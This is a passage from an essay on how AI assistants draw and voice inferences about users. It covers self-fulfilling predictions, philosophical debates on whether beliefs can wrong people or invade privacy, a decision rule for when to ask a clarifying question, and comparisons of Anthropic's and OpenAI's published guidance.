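Bauer and Gill give two explanations. The prediction may act as an anchor, so that people don't adjust far enough from it when they work out what others expect of them. It may also give borrowers an excuse, because they can reason that an investor who saw a prediction of selfishness and invested anyway can't have expected much back. Predictions from human experts had some of the same effects, but when the investor had gone against the prediction, only the algorithm's predictions were self-fulfilling.

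Asking people to respond to both predictions side by side may have exaggerated the difference, because it draws attention to the one way they differ. The game also involved strangers and a single decision. Nobody has shown that an assistant's remark about a user's character changes how she behaves over the following months.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people change their behaviour merely because they think an AI has predicted it. Most of their four studies, which had 1,305 participants in total, were based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't know the prediction when they chose. The contents were already fixed, so taking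 both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B when an AI's prediction had supposedly decided the contents, compared with 26% when a random wheel had. In the second, the shares were 42–45% and 15%. Across the two studies, believing in an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. When the researchers moved the problem to everyday settings such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

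In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the outcome of each. The "AI" gave each participant the same prediction every round, "both boxes" for some and "only Box B" for others. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people who faced the "both boxes" prediction increasingly took both. Naito and Shirado call this pattern self-fulfilling. Faith in AI isn't needed to explain it. The "both boxes" prediction left Box B empty every time, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing and had good reason to switch.

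Telling people a prediction can also make it wrong. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) illustrates this with a predictor that announces its own accuracy. Suppose that when people hear it is right 70% of the time, their behavior limits its accuracy to 65%, that when they hear 65%, they limit it to 60%, and so on. The only accuracy it can truthfully announce is then 50%, which is no better than guessing. The example is hypothetical, and there is less experimental evidence for self-defeating predictions than for self-fulfilling ones.

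The same reasoning applies to an assistant's forecasts. Let f(p) be the share of people who do something after hearing that the probability is p. The forecast is calibrated for the people who hear it only if

f(p) = p

Suppose 70% of people in Alice's position would work through a fever if no one gave them a forecast, but hearing the 70% figure persuades some of them to rest, so only 50% work. Stating the forecast has made it wrong. If a lower figure persuades fewer people, there may be a number between 50% and 70% that stays accurate after they hear it. But finding that number would be an odd goal for an assistant that wants Alice to recover, because a warning that gets her to rest is useful even if it makes the forecast wrong.

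### When to tell and when to hold back

Apart from being shown what an assistant has inferred, users have few defences against inferences they dislike. Wang and colleagues' participants could barely anticipate what a model would infer, and when they tried to reword texts to prevent an inference, they succeeded only 28% of the time. People who can't foresee or block an inference have to learn about it before they can object. Participants in both interview studies were also interested in seeing what a system had concluded about them, and Monteiro and colleagues' participants used the supporting messages to work out where it had gone wrong.

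These reasons apply most clearly to specific inferences that affect an answer. If an assistant has added a promise to stay reachable by phone because it assumed that Alice felt obliged to keep working, it should tell her about the assumption. She can then judge whether it holds for this email and delete the promise if it doesn't. Her reply would also be useful evidence, since she has little reason to accept a claim that would commit her to answering calls from bed.

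The case for restraint is stronger for verdicts on character and gloomy predictions. If the assistant adds that Alice can't say no, her agreement is weak evidence that this is true, and the description might become an excuse or an expectation. The experiments don't establish how large this risk is in ordinary chats, but she gains little from a verdict she didn't request. If she asks what the assistant has concluded about her, withholding the answer would be harder to defend, because she has decided that she wants to know.

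An assistant that withholds a prediction for fear of influencing the user should also avoid letting it narrow the user's options. In the repeated game with the boxes, participants never saw a prediction before they chose, but it still shaped their behaviour by leaving Box B empty. An assistant that expects a user to abandon a demanding course could have a similar effect by suggesting only easy ones.

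## Can a well-supported inference still wrong the person?

Monteiro and colleagues found that an assistant can be right about someone and still make her uncomfortable. Discomfort doesn't prove wrongdoing, and philosophers disagree about whether a well-supported conclusion can wrong the person it concerns. Some think that drawing the conclusion can itself be wrong, while others object only to careless reasoning or to what happens afterwards.

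Two cases help distinguish these positions. Nadia asks an assistant about ginger sweets for nausea, fragrance-free lotion and whether a certain cheese is pasteurised. The assistant correctly infers that she is pregnant. Ben asks for a six-month marathon training plan. He gave up two earlier plans in their third week, and the assistant expects him to give up this one too.

### The guest taken for a waiter

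In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu describes a dinner after a philosophy conference. A philosopher is walking back to the table when another diner, Jim, mistakes them for a waiter and asks where his water is. The philosopher looks like many of the waiters and unlike most philosophers, so Jim could say that he followed the evidence and meant no harm. Basu thinks this defence misses the point, because Jim regarded a colleague the way a scientist regards a planet. On her view, people owe each other a certain way of thinking, as well as decent words and actions.

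Basu uses other cases to separate the belief from its effects. In one, a racist hermit sees a photo of a man called Sanjeev in a university newsletter and concludes that Sanjeev smells of curry. The belief happens to be true, because Sanjeev has just cooked one, and he will never hear about it. Basu's intuition is that the hermit wrongs him anyway. Because the hermit reasons badly, she adds Sherlock Holmes, whose conclusions are well supported. In a 1985 film, the young Holmes infers from a custard stain and Watson's figure that Watson likes custard tarts, and Watson calls him rude. Basu thinks people resent Holmes because he treats everyone as an object to study, predict and manage. The scene is weak evidence for this, since Holmes comments on Watson's figure aloud, which would be rude even without any inference.

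Any view on which beliefs can wrong people has to explain how a moral reason could count against a belief. Whether a belief is insulting has no bearing on whether it is true. And if only poorly supported beliefs wrong people, the ordinary rules of evidence already forbid those beliefs, and morality adds nothing. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, try to solve both problems with a distinction from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Someone who takes the *participant stance* towards a person treats her as a partner in a relationship, who can give reasons and expect answers. Someone who takes the *objective stance* sees her as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained".

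Marušić and White's main example comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. In Ripley's room, Marge finds a ring she gave to her missing fiancé, and she shows it to the fiancé's father as a sign of foul play. He dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. He has misjudged the evidence, but Marušić and White think the deeper wrong is that he explains her belief away instead of answering it. They argue that there are two sound ways to respond when someone tells you something. You can treat the person's words as evidence and estimate how reliable they are, or you can believe the *person*, which you are entitled to do unless you have a reason for doubt. Since both are rational, you can have a moral reason to choose the second without having to reason badly.

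This is the most careful defence of the idea that beliefs can wrong people, but it works best when the person has said something. Nadia hasn't mentioned a pregnancy to the assistant, so the assistant has no statement of hers to disbelieve.

### The case for following the evidence

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, find these examples intuitive but reject the conclusion that a belief can wrong someone. ("Doxastic" means relating to belief.) They begin with a case from Basu and Schroeder's *Doxastic Wronging* (2018). A man who has stopped drinking comes home sober from a reception where a colleague spilled wine on his sleeve. His partner smells the wine and believes he is drinking again.

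Basu and Schroeder want to say that she wrongs him without requiring her to ignore good evidence. They rely partly on *moral encroachment*, the view that a belief needs stronger evidence when more is morally at stake. The smell of wine might be enough evidence for a belief about what the departmental reception served, but not for a belief that could damage a relationship.

Enoch and Spectre reply by replacing the belief with a probability. Suppose the partner never quite believes that he is drinking, but her confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.8. He would be hurt in much the same way and might want the same apology. Yet wine on a sleeve is evidence of drinking, so her confidence ought to rise. Requiring stronger evidence for belief doesn't explain this hurt, since she never formed the belief.

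A bolder view, on which moral duties can override the evidence, would require the partner to think something like "my evidence shows that he is drinking, and I believe he isn't", which is barely coherent. Enoch and Spectre add that the view could defeat itself, because if believing it had bad political effects, people would, by its own standard, have a moral reason not to believe it.

Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, defends the middle position that beliefs can wrong people but degrees of confidence can't, because belief has special connections to blame and to inquiry. For example, someone who has made up her mind tends to stop asking questions. If this view applies to assistants, the form of a stored note would matter morally. An assistant that stored "User is pregnant" instead of an 80% chance that Nadia is pregnant would be treating an open question as settled.

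Enoch and Spectre also doubt that the evidence in cases like Jim's is as good as it looks. They set out four claims about a party:

1. Almost all the guests are white, and almost all the staff are not.
2. A non-white person picked arbitrarily is unlikely to be a guest.
3. This non-white person is unlikely to be a guest.
4. This person is not a guest.

They accept the first two but argue that the third is very hard to justify, because it assumes that this person is typical of the group, which doesn't follow from having no information that sets her apart.

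The reasoning can fail a step earlier. Enoch and Spectre treat the second claim as following trivially from the first, at least on one reading, but it also depends on how many guests and staff there are. If 95% of 500 guests are white and 95% of 20 staff are not, the party has 25 non-white guests and 19 non-white staff, so a non-white person there is more likely to be a guest. Their doubt about the third claim, though, seems too strong. When the numbers favour one answer and nothing else is known, people reasonably use them, as doctors do. But usually something else is known. A waiter tends to wear a uniform and carry a tray, and Jim apparently paid more attention to skin colour than to either.

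If beliefs don't wrong people, Enoch and Spectre suggest that these examples may feel so personal because of duties connected with a belief. The partner may owe the man a chance to explain before she decides, and Jim may owe a fellow guest a second look. A racist attitude may also have led Jim to stop looking so soon. They compare the wish that a partner simply think well of us with the wish that someone find us attractive. Such a wish can matter enormously even if no one is at fault when it goes unfulfilled.

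For the design of assistants, these surrounding duties matter more than how the debate is settled. Software probably can't take a participant stance towards anyone, so it may be unable to wrong Nadia in Basu's sense. But the company that builds the assistant can be careless, because it decides how much evidence the assistant needs, whether the assistant looks for other explanations, and whether Nadia gets a chance to respond.

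### Does an inference invade privacy?

A second dispute is about rights over information. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends what he calls the Inference Principle: anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, so he infers that Smith does. Smith didn't realise that dialysis revealed this and would rather Tom didn't know. Mainz argues that Tom does nothing wrong, because he learned both facts legitimately and only put them together.

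Mainz's argument borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. Mainz applies the same reasoning to machine learning, using the example of a data scientist called Tim. Tim's neighbour Jones likes to talk about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, and uses the model to calculate how likely Jones is to do so. Jones wanted to keep his politics to himself, but on Mainz's principle Tim hasn't violated his privacy.

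Rumbold and Wilson are among Mainz's opponents. Their paper, *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, opens with the case of an app called Radar, which the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched in 2014. People who signed up received an alert if someone they followed on Twitter seemed distressed or suicidal. The tweets were public, but the people who wrote them hadn't signed up for the app. Rumbold and Wilson hold that using what someone has made public, or what others infer from it, can violate that person's right to privacy.

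Mainz replies that a person who gives up her privacy over some information also gives it up over whatever follows from that information. This is the weakest part of his case. Smith's kidney trouble follows from what he said only when combined with a medical fact he didn't know, so he could hardly have agreed to reveal his condition. Jones's vote doesn't strictly follow even with the statistics, because some owners of that truck vote Democrat.

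Critics can also compare inference to X-raying someone's safe. If a prediction reveals the contents about as reliably as the X-ray does, it is hard to see why only the X-ray should violate the owner's privacy. Mainz could answer that the safe's owner disclosed nothing, while Smith chose to talk about his treatment. But that answer relies heavily on a choice Smith made without knowing what it would reveal.

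Mainz has a stronger argument in the case of private thoughts. If Tom violates Smith's rights merely by drawing a conclusion in his head, then thoughts can violate rights, which many philosophers find unacceptable. The argument is weaker for Tim, who collected data, built a model and ran a query about one neighbour. On the philosopher Munch's account, privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry, which could explain the difference. Munch's example is PRISM, a US surveillance programme that mostly collected data without examining it. The programme could plausibly violate people's rights even if nobody learned anything about them.

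On a view like this, an assistant that guesses Nadia is pregnant while answering her question about cheese is more like Tom, while a provider that scans every account for pregnant users is more like Tim, even if both reach the same conclusion about her.

Mainz's principle also doesn't apply to information obtained by deception, which matters for chatbots. Mainz grants that Tom may have deceived Smith if he asks about dialysis because he knows what the answer will reveal and Smith doesn't. For the same reason, the principle wouldn't cover an assistant that asks Nadia a friendly question about vitamins to confirm a pregnancy.

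*Predictive Privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) takes a much stricter view. It argues that a system violates someone's *predictive privacy* when it uses data about many other people to predict personal information about her without her knowledge or against her will. An earlier paper with the same title (Mühlhoff, 2021) describes a "prediction gap" between knowing something about a group and predicting it of one person. Enoch and Spectre, who disagree with Basu about nearly everything else, worry about the same gap. Nadia's questions could also have come from someone having chemotherapy, which can cause nausea and make some cheeses risky too.

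Mühlhoff's definition draws attention to the people whose data made the prediction possible, whom Mainz leaves out. They may have disclosed their own pregnancies without intending to expose anyone else's. Mühlhoff therefore treats data protection as a collective matter and wants regulators to limit the "prediction power" of platform companies. But the definition is too broad. Almost everything a language model infers relies on text by other people, and users rarely know about it. Taken literally, the definition could make it wrong for an assistant to guess that a user who writes about her toddler is tired. It is more plausible when limited to sensitive matters.

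### The setting in which she said it

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the social setting it comes from. The theory doesn't start by classifying information as public or private. A patient tells a doctor her medical history because she expects to benefit, and, as OpenMined's *Conference Talk Summary* points out, she doesn't expect the doctor to tell her his own. If the doctor passes her history to her employer, he violates the norms of the setting in which she shared it.

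Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes an information flow by five parameters. The least obvious is the *transmission principle*, the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence or in exchange for payment. The table compares Nadia's message with one possible later use of it.

| Parameter | Nadia asks about lotion | The provider tells an advertiser that she is pregnant |
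|---|---|---|
| Sender | Nadia | The provider |
| Recipient | The assistant | The advertiser |
| Subject | Nadia | Nadia |
| Information type | A shopping preference | Her health |
| Transmission principle | To get an answer | To sell advertising |

Nadia typed the original messages voluntarily, but she still has good grounds to complain because everything except the subject has changed. This also fits the unease about advertisers that participants felt in the study by Monteiro and colleagues.

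The theory is less clear about an inference that stays inside the assistant. The type of information has changed from shopping to health, but nobody new has received it. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) proposes combining the theory with differential privacy, a mathematical standard that hides individuals' data in a database by adding noise. This is partly meant to help the theory cover more of the flows in machine learning. Differential privacy offers little help with a guess about Nadia from her own messages, since an assistant needs to respond to what she specifically wrote.

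The norms are also unsettled. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes contextual integrity as perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. But the theory needs a recognisable setting, and a user can treat an assistant as a shop, a clinic and a confidant within ten minutes. A pharmacist who heard Nadia's questions would probably guess, and few customers would mind. They might mind if a supermarket's loyalty scheme did the same, and it isn't obvious which of the two an assistant resembles.

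### What the assistant may do about the pregnancy

None of these philosophers discusses Nadia, but their positions have fairly clear implications for her.

| Position | Drawing the inference | Using it to answer her | Voicing it to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief should follow evidence (Enoch and Spectre) | Fine if the evidence is strong enough | Wrong if it harms her or breaks a duty to her | Wrong on the same grounds |
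| Beliefs can wrong (Basu) | Can wrong her if it treats her only as a case to classify | Can be a form of care | Can be respectful if it invites her own account |
| Inference Principle (Mainz) | No violation of privacy | Not settled by the principle | Not settled by the principle |
| Predictive privacy (Mühlhoff) | A violation if she doesn't know or objects | Makes the violation more serious | Ends the secrecy, but too late for this inference |
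| Contextual integrity (Nissenbaum) | Unclear | Fits if it serves what she asked for | Fits if only she will see it |

The positions differ most on whether drawing the inference can itself wrong the person, and drawing it is also the hardest step to control. A model trained on a lot of text about pregnancy will probably connect nausea with soft cheese whether or not its developers want it to. Developers have more control over whether the assistant saves the conclusion, acts on it or mentions it.

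Stating the inference could easily be the worst of these for Nadia. She may share a tablet with someone she hasn't told, or she may not have decided whether to continue the pregnancy. If the assistant saves the inference, a note that she is pregnant could still be there after a miscarriage. The assistant doesn't need the inference to warn her about the cheese. It can tell anyone who asks that unpasteurised soft cheese is risky during pregnancy and for people with weakened immunity, which warns Nadia without claiming to know anything about her.

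That solution won't cover every case. If she asks for a workout plan, a plan that allows for pregnancy would look different from the start, and she might be puzzled if the assistant didn't explain why. The assistant could instead ask everyone who wants a workout plan about injuries, health conditions and pregnancy, as a gym might. She can then choose what to disclose.

### Predicting what someone will choose

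Ben's case differs from Nadia's because whether he finishes the plan is partly up to him. In earlier work that Basu quotes, Marušić argues that we distort our relationships with people close to us if we try to predict what they will do, even from excellent evidence. He also thinks people who set out to do something difficult can be justified in believing they will succeed against the odds, and that their friends would wrong them by not believing it too.

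Marušić and White give the example of a partner who has betrayed your trust and promises not to do it again. You could believe the promise, distrust it, or estimate from the sort of person he is that there is a 60% chance he will keep it. Even if the estimate is accurate, you treat his promise as one more piece of data when you make it, which leaves no room for believing *him*.

Basu summarises a more moderate position, which Paul and Morton defend in *Believing in Others*. They contrast a rational perspective, in which we engage with someone's reasons, with a diagnostic one, in which we explain and predict their behaviour as if it were a mechanism. They think the evidence often permits more than one reasonable policy for responding to it, and that relationships can influence which one we adopt. They also think we wrong people close to us if we switch to the diagnostic perspective too readily.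 The evidence about Ben is that he abandoned two plans, which is hardly overwhelming.

But good friends predict each other constantly. Basu herself thinks Marušić goes too far, because anticipating what someone will do can be thoughtful. A friend who knows that Ben loses interest in winter might offer to run with him in January. Doctors do something similar when they prescribe a once-a-day drug to a patient they expect would forget one taken four times a day. Marušić and White also accept that an objective attitude isn't always objectionable.

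Ben may even have a duty to predict his own behavior. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents should take account of the ways they are likely to go wrong. Some people think this evades responsibility, because Ben would be treating his own quitting as outside his control. White rejects that objection but accepts that it has some truth. If Ben ought to plan around his third-week slump, an assistant that helps him do it is hardly treating him as an object.

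Other philosophers look for a form of support that doesn't require false beliefs. Rioux, in *Interpersonal hope and loving attention*, argues that friendship gives us special reasons to hope that the people we love will reach their difficult goals. Soter (2025), in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, argues for *acceptance*, which generally means treating something as true when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. An assistant has no duties of friendship to Ben, but it can act the same way. It can estimate a 70% chance that he will stop and still write the full plan on the assumption that he won't.

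Most of these positions therefore allow the assistant to draw the inference about Ben. Enoch and Spectre would require only adequate evidence. Under Mainz's principle, the inference doesn't violate Ben's privacy, because he supplied the history himself. Mühlhoff's definition applies less clearly than it did to Nadia, because the forecast relies heavily on Ben's own record. Using what he said about old training plans to write a new one also fits contextual integrity, but passing that information to a health insurer would not. Marušić's view is the exception, and it applies most strictly to people close to Ben.

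How the assistant states the forecast matters a lot. In a conversation with Lawfare, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that many predictions about people are veiled commands, such as telling a student that she is going to fail. Telling Ben that he will probably quit is open to the same objection, even if it doesn't affect how he behaves. It also gives him little to respond to. If the assistant instead says that both earlier plans stopped in the third week, when the long runs began, he has a reason he can answer. He might say that he had shin splints then, or that he has since changed jobs. Marušić and White call this mutual answerability, and it is possible only if the assistant revises the plan in response.

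Acting on an inference without telling the user is harder to defend for Ben than for Nadia. If the assistant leaves a risky cheese out of Nadia's recipes, she still gets what she wanted with one ingredient changed. If it expects Ben to quit and quietly writes him an easier programme, he doesn't get the marathon plan he asked for, and he has no chance to explain why this attempt is different. The assistant could still build in a lighter third week, as long as it tells him why and lets him take it out.

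## How should an uncertain inference be put into words?

When an assistant has good reason to mention an inference, its wording determines how much it claims. In Alice's sick-leave email, the guess that she feels pressure to keep working affects only whether to promise that she will stay reachable by phone.

| Option | What the assistant might write | What it claims about her |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | The draft alone | Nothing openly, though the draft may rely on a guess |
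| Ask | "Do you want to offer to stay reachable by phone?" | Nothing |
| Answer conditionally | "If you are worried about your manager's reaction, add this line." | Nothing, but it raises the possibility |
| Hedge and give the evidence | "You offered to send the handoff, so I guessed you might want to stay reachable." | A guess, with the message behind it |
| Assert | "You feel guilty about taking time off." | A fact about her mind |

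### From silence to assertion

Leaving an inference unstated works well when one answer suits everybody. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, has an example in which a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The user might be a child, or a parent with a child listening. OpenAI recommends replying that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, and it classes a flat "no" as a violation. The assistant doesn't have to reveal a guess about the user's age, or even make one. A plain, polite sick note without any promise also avoids the need for a guess about Alice. But an answer written for everybody can suit some people poorly, and an adult who sincerely wants to know about the tooth fairy gets an evasive reply.

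If the draft already depends on the guess, the assistant should tell Alice about the guess. Otherwise she may not notice the promise in the draft, or may assume it is standard wording.

A question leaves the decision to the user, and it should be about the decision itself. "Do you want to offer to stay reachable?" is quick to answer. "Do you feel under pressure at work?" is more intrusive, and the answer wouldn't settle what the email should promise, since someone under no pressure may be happy to take a call.

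A conditional answer lets the user pick the version that applies to her without having to reply. This works for one or two uncertainties, but three independent yes-or-no questions already require eight versions. The condition can also reveal the guess. If Nadia asks about cheese and the answer begins "if you are pregnant", anyone who shares her tablet can see that guess.

A hedged guess stated with its evidence is most useful when the assistant has already acted on the guess, because it gives the user something specific to correct. Alice can reply that the handoff will take five minutes and that she plans to switch her phone off afterwards. The father in Google's golf example could only say no to "You love golf," but if the assistant said, "You have hundreds of photos from a golf course, so I looked for hotels near one," he could see where the mistake came from and explain that his son is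 the one who plays.

An assistant can assert things the user said, such as the fever. If it asserts that Alice feels guilty, she has to either accept the description or contradict a claim that sounds certain.

### What a hedge should weaken

A hedge can express low confidence in a specific claim, or it can make the claim so vague that almost nobody would deny it. "I'm going on one sentence, but you may want to take calls tonight" is a specific claim made with low confidence. "You may sometimes feel pressure at work" is true of nearly everyone with a job, like the statements Forer's students accepted about themselves. Alice would probably agree with it, but the assistant would learn almost nothing about the email from her agreement.

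The word "may" also covers too wide a range of probabilities. Monteiro and colleagues' system used it for a conclusion about Alice that it rated 78% likely, but "may" would fit a 20% chance just as well. "Probably" at least means the chance is above half.

A number is more exact, but that helps only if someone has checked such numbers against the truth. If Alice saw "78%", she couldn't tell whether to trust it more than the poor confidence scores in Shaikh and colleagues' screen study. The sentence about the handoff is more useful to her because she can judge for herself what the handoff shows.

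In experiments by Bauer and Gill and by Lee and colleagues, people acted on inaccurate predictions and believed invented ones, which is some reason to avoid firm wording. But neither experiment compared firm and hedged versions of the same prediction, so they don't show how much hedging would have helped. A hedged guess could still anchor people's expectations. An assistant shouldn't rely on "probably" to make a prediction harmless when it is as consequential as telling a user they will fail a course.

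### When to ask

Whether to ask depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, E the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and Q the cost of a question, including the user's time and patience. Acting on the guess costs (1 − p) × E on average, so the assistant should ask when

(1 − p) × E > Q

Equivalently, the assistant should ask when p is below 1 − Q/E. If an error is ten times as bad as a question, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 90% confident.

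| Cost of an error, in questions | Ask below this confidence | What to do at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Act on the guess |
| 2 | 50% | Act on the guess |
| 4 | 75% | Act on the guess |
| 5 | 80% | Ask |
| 10 | 90% | Ask |
| 100 | 99% | Ask |

In Alice's case, how bad an error is depends on who sends the email. If she reads the draft first and the assistant points out the promise, deleting it takes about as long as answering a question, so the assistant can guess and move on. If an agent sends the email itself, she may learn of the promise only when her manager rings. An error might then be twenty times as bad as a question, so the agent would need 95% confidence to guess rather than ask.

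OpenAI draws a similar distinction in the Model Spec. It wants agents to err on the side of caution when a user's goals are unclear, and to limit consequences that can't be undone. In one example, a user asks an assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists the flights, the hotel, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks whether all of this is right. The user can check half a dozen assumptions by answering one question.

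The rule compares asking with acting on the guess, but the assistant can also ignore the guess. Suppose that wrongly adding the promise is as bad as asking ten questions, and wrongly leaving it out is as bad as asking two. If p is the probability that the guess is right, the expected harm, measured in questions, is 10 × (1 − p) for adding the promise and 2 × p for leaving it out. Asking counts as 1, so it is the best option only when p is between 50% and 90%. Below 50%, the assistant should leave the promise out without asking. Without this third option, an assistant following the rule would ask every user about a divorce that only 2% of them are going through.

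Answers can be wrong too. If acting on the user's answer leads to the right result with probability r, asking is worthwhile when

(r − p) × E > Q

If r is 95% and an error is ten times as bad as asking a question, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. When the question is whether Alice wants to take calls, r is close to 1 because she knows the answer. When the question is whether she has an unusual fear of failure, r is much lower because people agree with such descriptions too easily.

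The rule also needs an accurate p. Suppose a system reports 92% confidence in guesses that are right 75% of the time. If a wrong guess is as bad as asking ten questions, the system will act without asking, even though acting does as much harm on average as asking 2.5 questions. As Shaikh and colleagues suggested, underconfidence usually does less damage when errors are serious, because it only leads to some unnecessary questions.

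Developers haven't solved this problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists expressing calibrated uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques, and describes getting models to follow the Spec well as an active area of research.

The burden a question places on the user also depends on its subject. Nadia can answer whether she is pregnant as quickly as whether she likes blue cheese, but the pregnancy question can reveal something private to someone else in the room, and she can see from it what the assistant suspects. For a guess like this, Q may be larger than E, and general advice about the cheese is better than either a question or a guess.

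### The cost of constant hedging

An assistant that applied this rule to every small uncertainty would be exhausting. In response to user feedback about a similar problem, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to cut unnecessary caveats that could interrupt a conversation, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Constant hedging is also uninformative. If an assistant puts "may" in front of every statement about Alice, she can't tell which ones it is nearly sure of and which it considers only slightly more likely than not. It should state her fever and the handoff plainly and hedge only the guess about the phone.

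Asking too many questions can make the answers useless in a similar way. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. If a user always says yes, the result is right exactly as often as if the assistant had acted on its guesses without asking. In the formula, r equals p, so asking adds the burden Q without improving the result.

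In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its models, Askell and Carlsmith reject a "watered-down, hedge-everything" idea of helpfulness. They want Claude to speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults. They also worry that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that covering itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. A hedge meant mainly to protect the company also puts self-protection ahead of the user's needs.

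These objections are a good reason to ask and hedge less often, but they don't justify presenting guesses as facts. A question is also less of a burden if the assistant answers first. It can write Alice's whole email without the promise to take calls, then ask whether she wants to add it. She can ignore the question and send the email as it is.

Anthropic's published instructions follow this approach. Claude should try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and keep disclaimers brief. Anthropic also limits some models to one question per reply.

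### What Anthropic lets Claude say about a user's mind

A *system prompt* is text that a company puts before the user's first message to guide the assistant. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, instructs Claude to avoid claims about anyone's mental state, conditions or motivation, including the user's, and not to speculate about motives unless someone specifically asks. Anthropic's reason is that Claude depends on what the user tells it and cannot verify it.

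Under this rule, Claude shouldn't volunteer that Alice feels guilty. Even "you may feel under pressure" looks doubtful, because a hedged claim about her mental state is still a claim about it. Claude could ask about the phone call or offer a conditional statement. If Alice asks what her message suggests about her, Claude may answer.

The rule for diagnoses is stricter. Claude shouldn't name a mental-health condition that the user hasn't disclosed, even in passing. For example, it shouldn't explain a user's low mood as "depression" unless she has used the word, but it can describe what she is going through and suggest a doctor or therapist. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude shouldn't link her eating to a relationship or a trauma she never mentioned. It can reflect what she said and ask what connections she sees.

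Anthropic applies similar caution even to names. Claude shouldn't use a name it has inferred from an email address or username, because doing so makes a claim about who the person is. If a family shares an account, Claude could easily call one person by another's name.

But the same prompt includes an instruction for Claude to share its concerns openly if it notices signs that someone is unknowingly experiencing mania, psychosis or dissociation. To do this, Claude has to infer something about the person's mental state and raise it unasked. The prompt doesn't include an explanation of how the two instructions fit together, but the decision rule may explain the exception, because staying silent could do serious harm and someone who doesn't know that she has symptoms is unlikely to ask about them.

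Claude could follow both instructions, at least in spirit, by expressing concern without offering a diagnosis. For example, it might write, "You've mentioned three nights without sleep and a plan to invest all your savings tomorrow, and I'm concerned about you." This doesn't tell the user that she is manic, and it does little harm if she is a new parent making an unwise investment. Mild wording matters because these conditions are uncommon and, as with the divorce detector, many people who show apparent signs won't have one.

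Even this sentence partly conflicts with another instruction in the prompt. When mental-health concerns emerge over a conversation, Anthropic wants Claude to raise them kindly, without recounting or auditing what came before. Someone in distress might well hear a list of her own remarks as an accusation. But without any of the evidence, she can't tell whether Claude has noticed something real or misread a joke.

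### Different models, different rules

Anthropic's instructions vary between models. The table compares the September prompt with the 9 November versions of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026).

| Instruction in the published prompt | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid claims about a user's mental state or motives | Yes | No | Yes |
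| Don't name a diagnosis the user hasn't disclosed | Yes | No | No |
| Don't diagnose anyone with a mental-health condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share concern openly about signs of mania or psychosis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask at most one question per reply | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generally don't quote or paraphrase the user unless asked | No | Yes | Yes |
| Don't ask safety assessment questions in a suspected crisis | No | Yes | Yes |

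The rule against quoting or paraphrasing users exists because doing so can seem rude. But the rule also discourages the kind of hedge that users can check most easily, since "you offered to send the handoff" paraphrases Alice's message. The word "generally" in the rule allows some exceptions, and an assistant that has acted on a guess has a better reason to mention the evidence than one that merely repeats the user's request.

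The last rule goes against the simple advice to ask when errors could do serious harm. In a suspected crisis, Anthropic wants Claude to express concern directly and offer resources instead of questioning the person. The prompt gives no reason, but the rule is consistent with the formula if questions could distress the person or would get unreliable answers.

In the Opus 4.8 prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude not to attribute its behaviour to its system prompt. Users can't see the prompt, and Anthropic thinks citing hidden rules would replace Claude's actual reasoning. If Alice asks why Claude won't comment on her state of mind, Claude can truthfully reply that it has only one message to go on, which is also the reason for the rule against such comments. But if the rule stopped Claude from commenting, this reply leaves out part of the cause.

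A missing instruction doesn't mean that Opus 5 freely analyses its users. Simon Willison, a software developer, suggests that people can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to. On that reading, Anthropic may have dropped a line because the newer model no longer needed it. The published prompts are also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Updates to these prompts don't apply to developers who build on Claude through its API.

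### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Model Spec focuses more on what users want than on what they feel. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI asks the assistant to give a robust answer or a safe guess when the user's intent is unclear, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. The assistant should generally assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, and it should avoid trivial questions.

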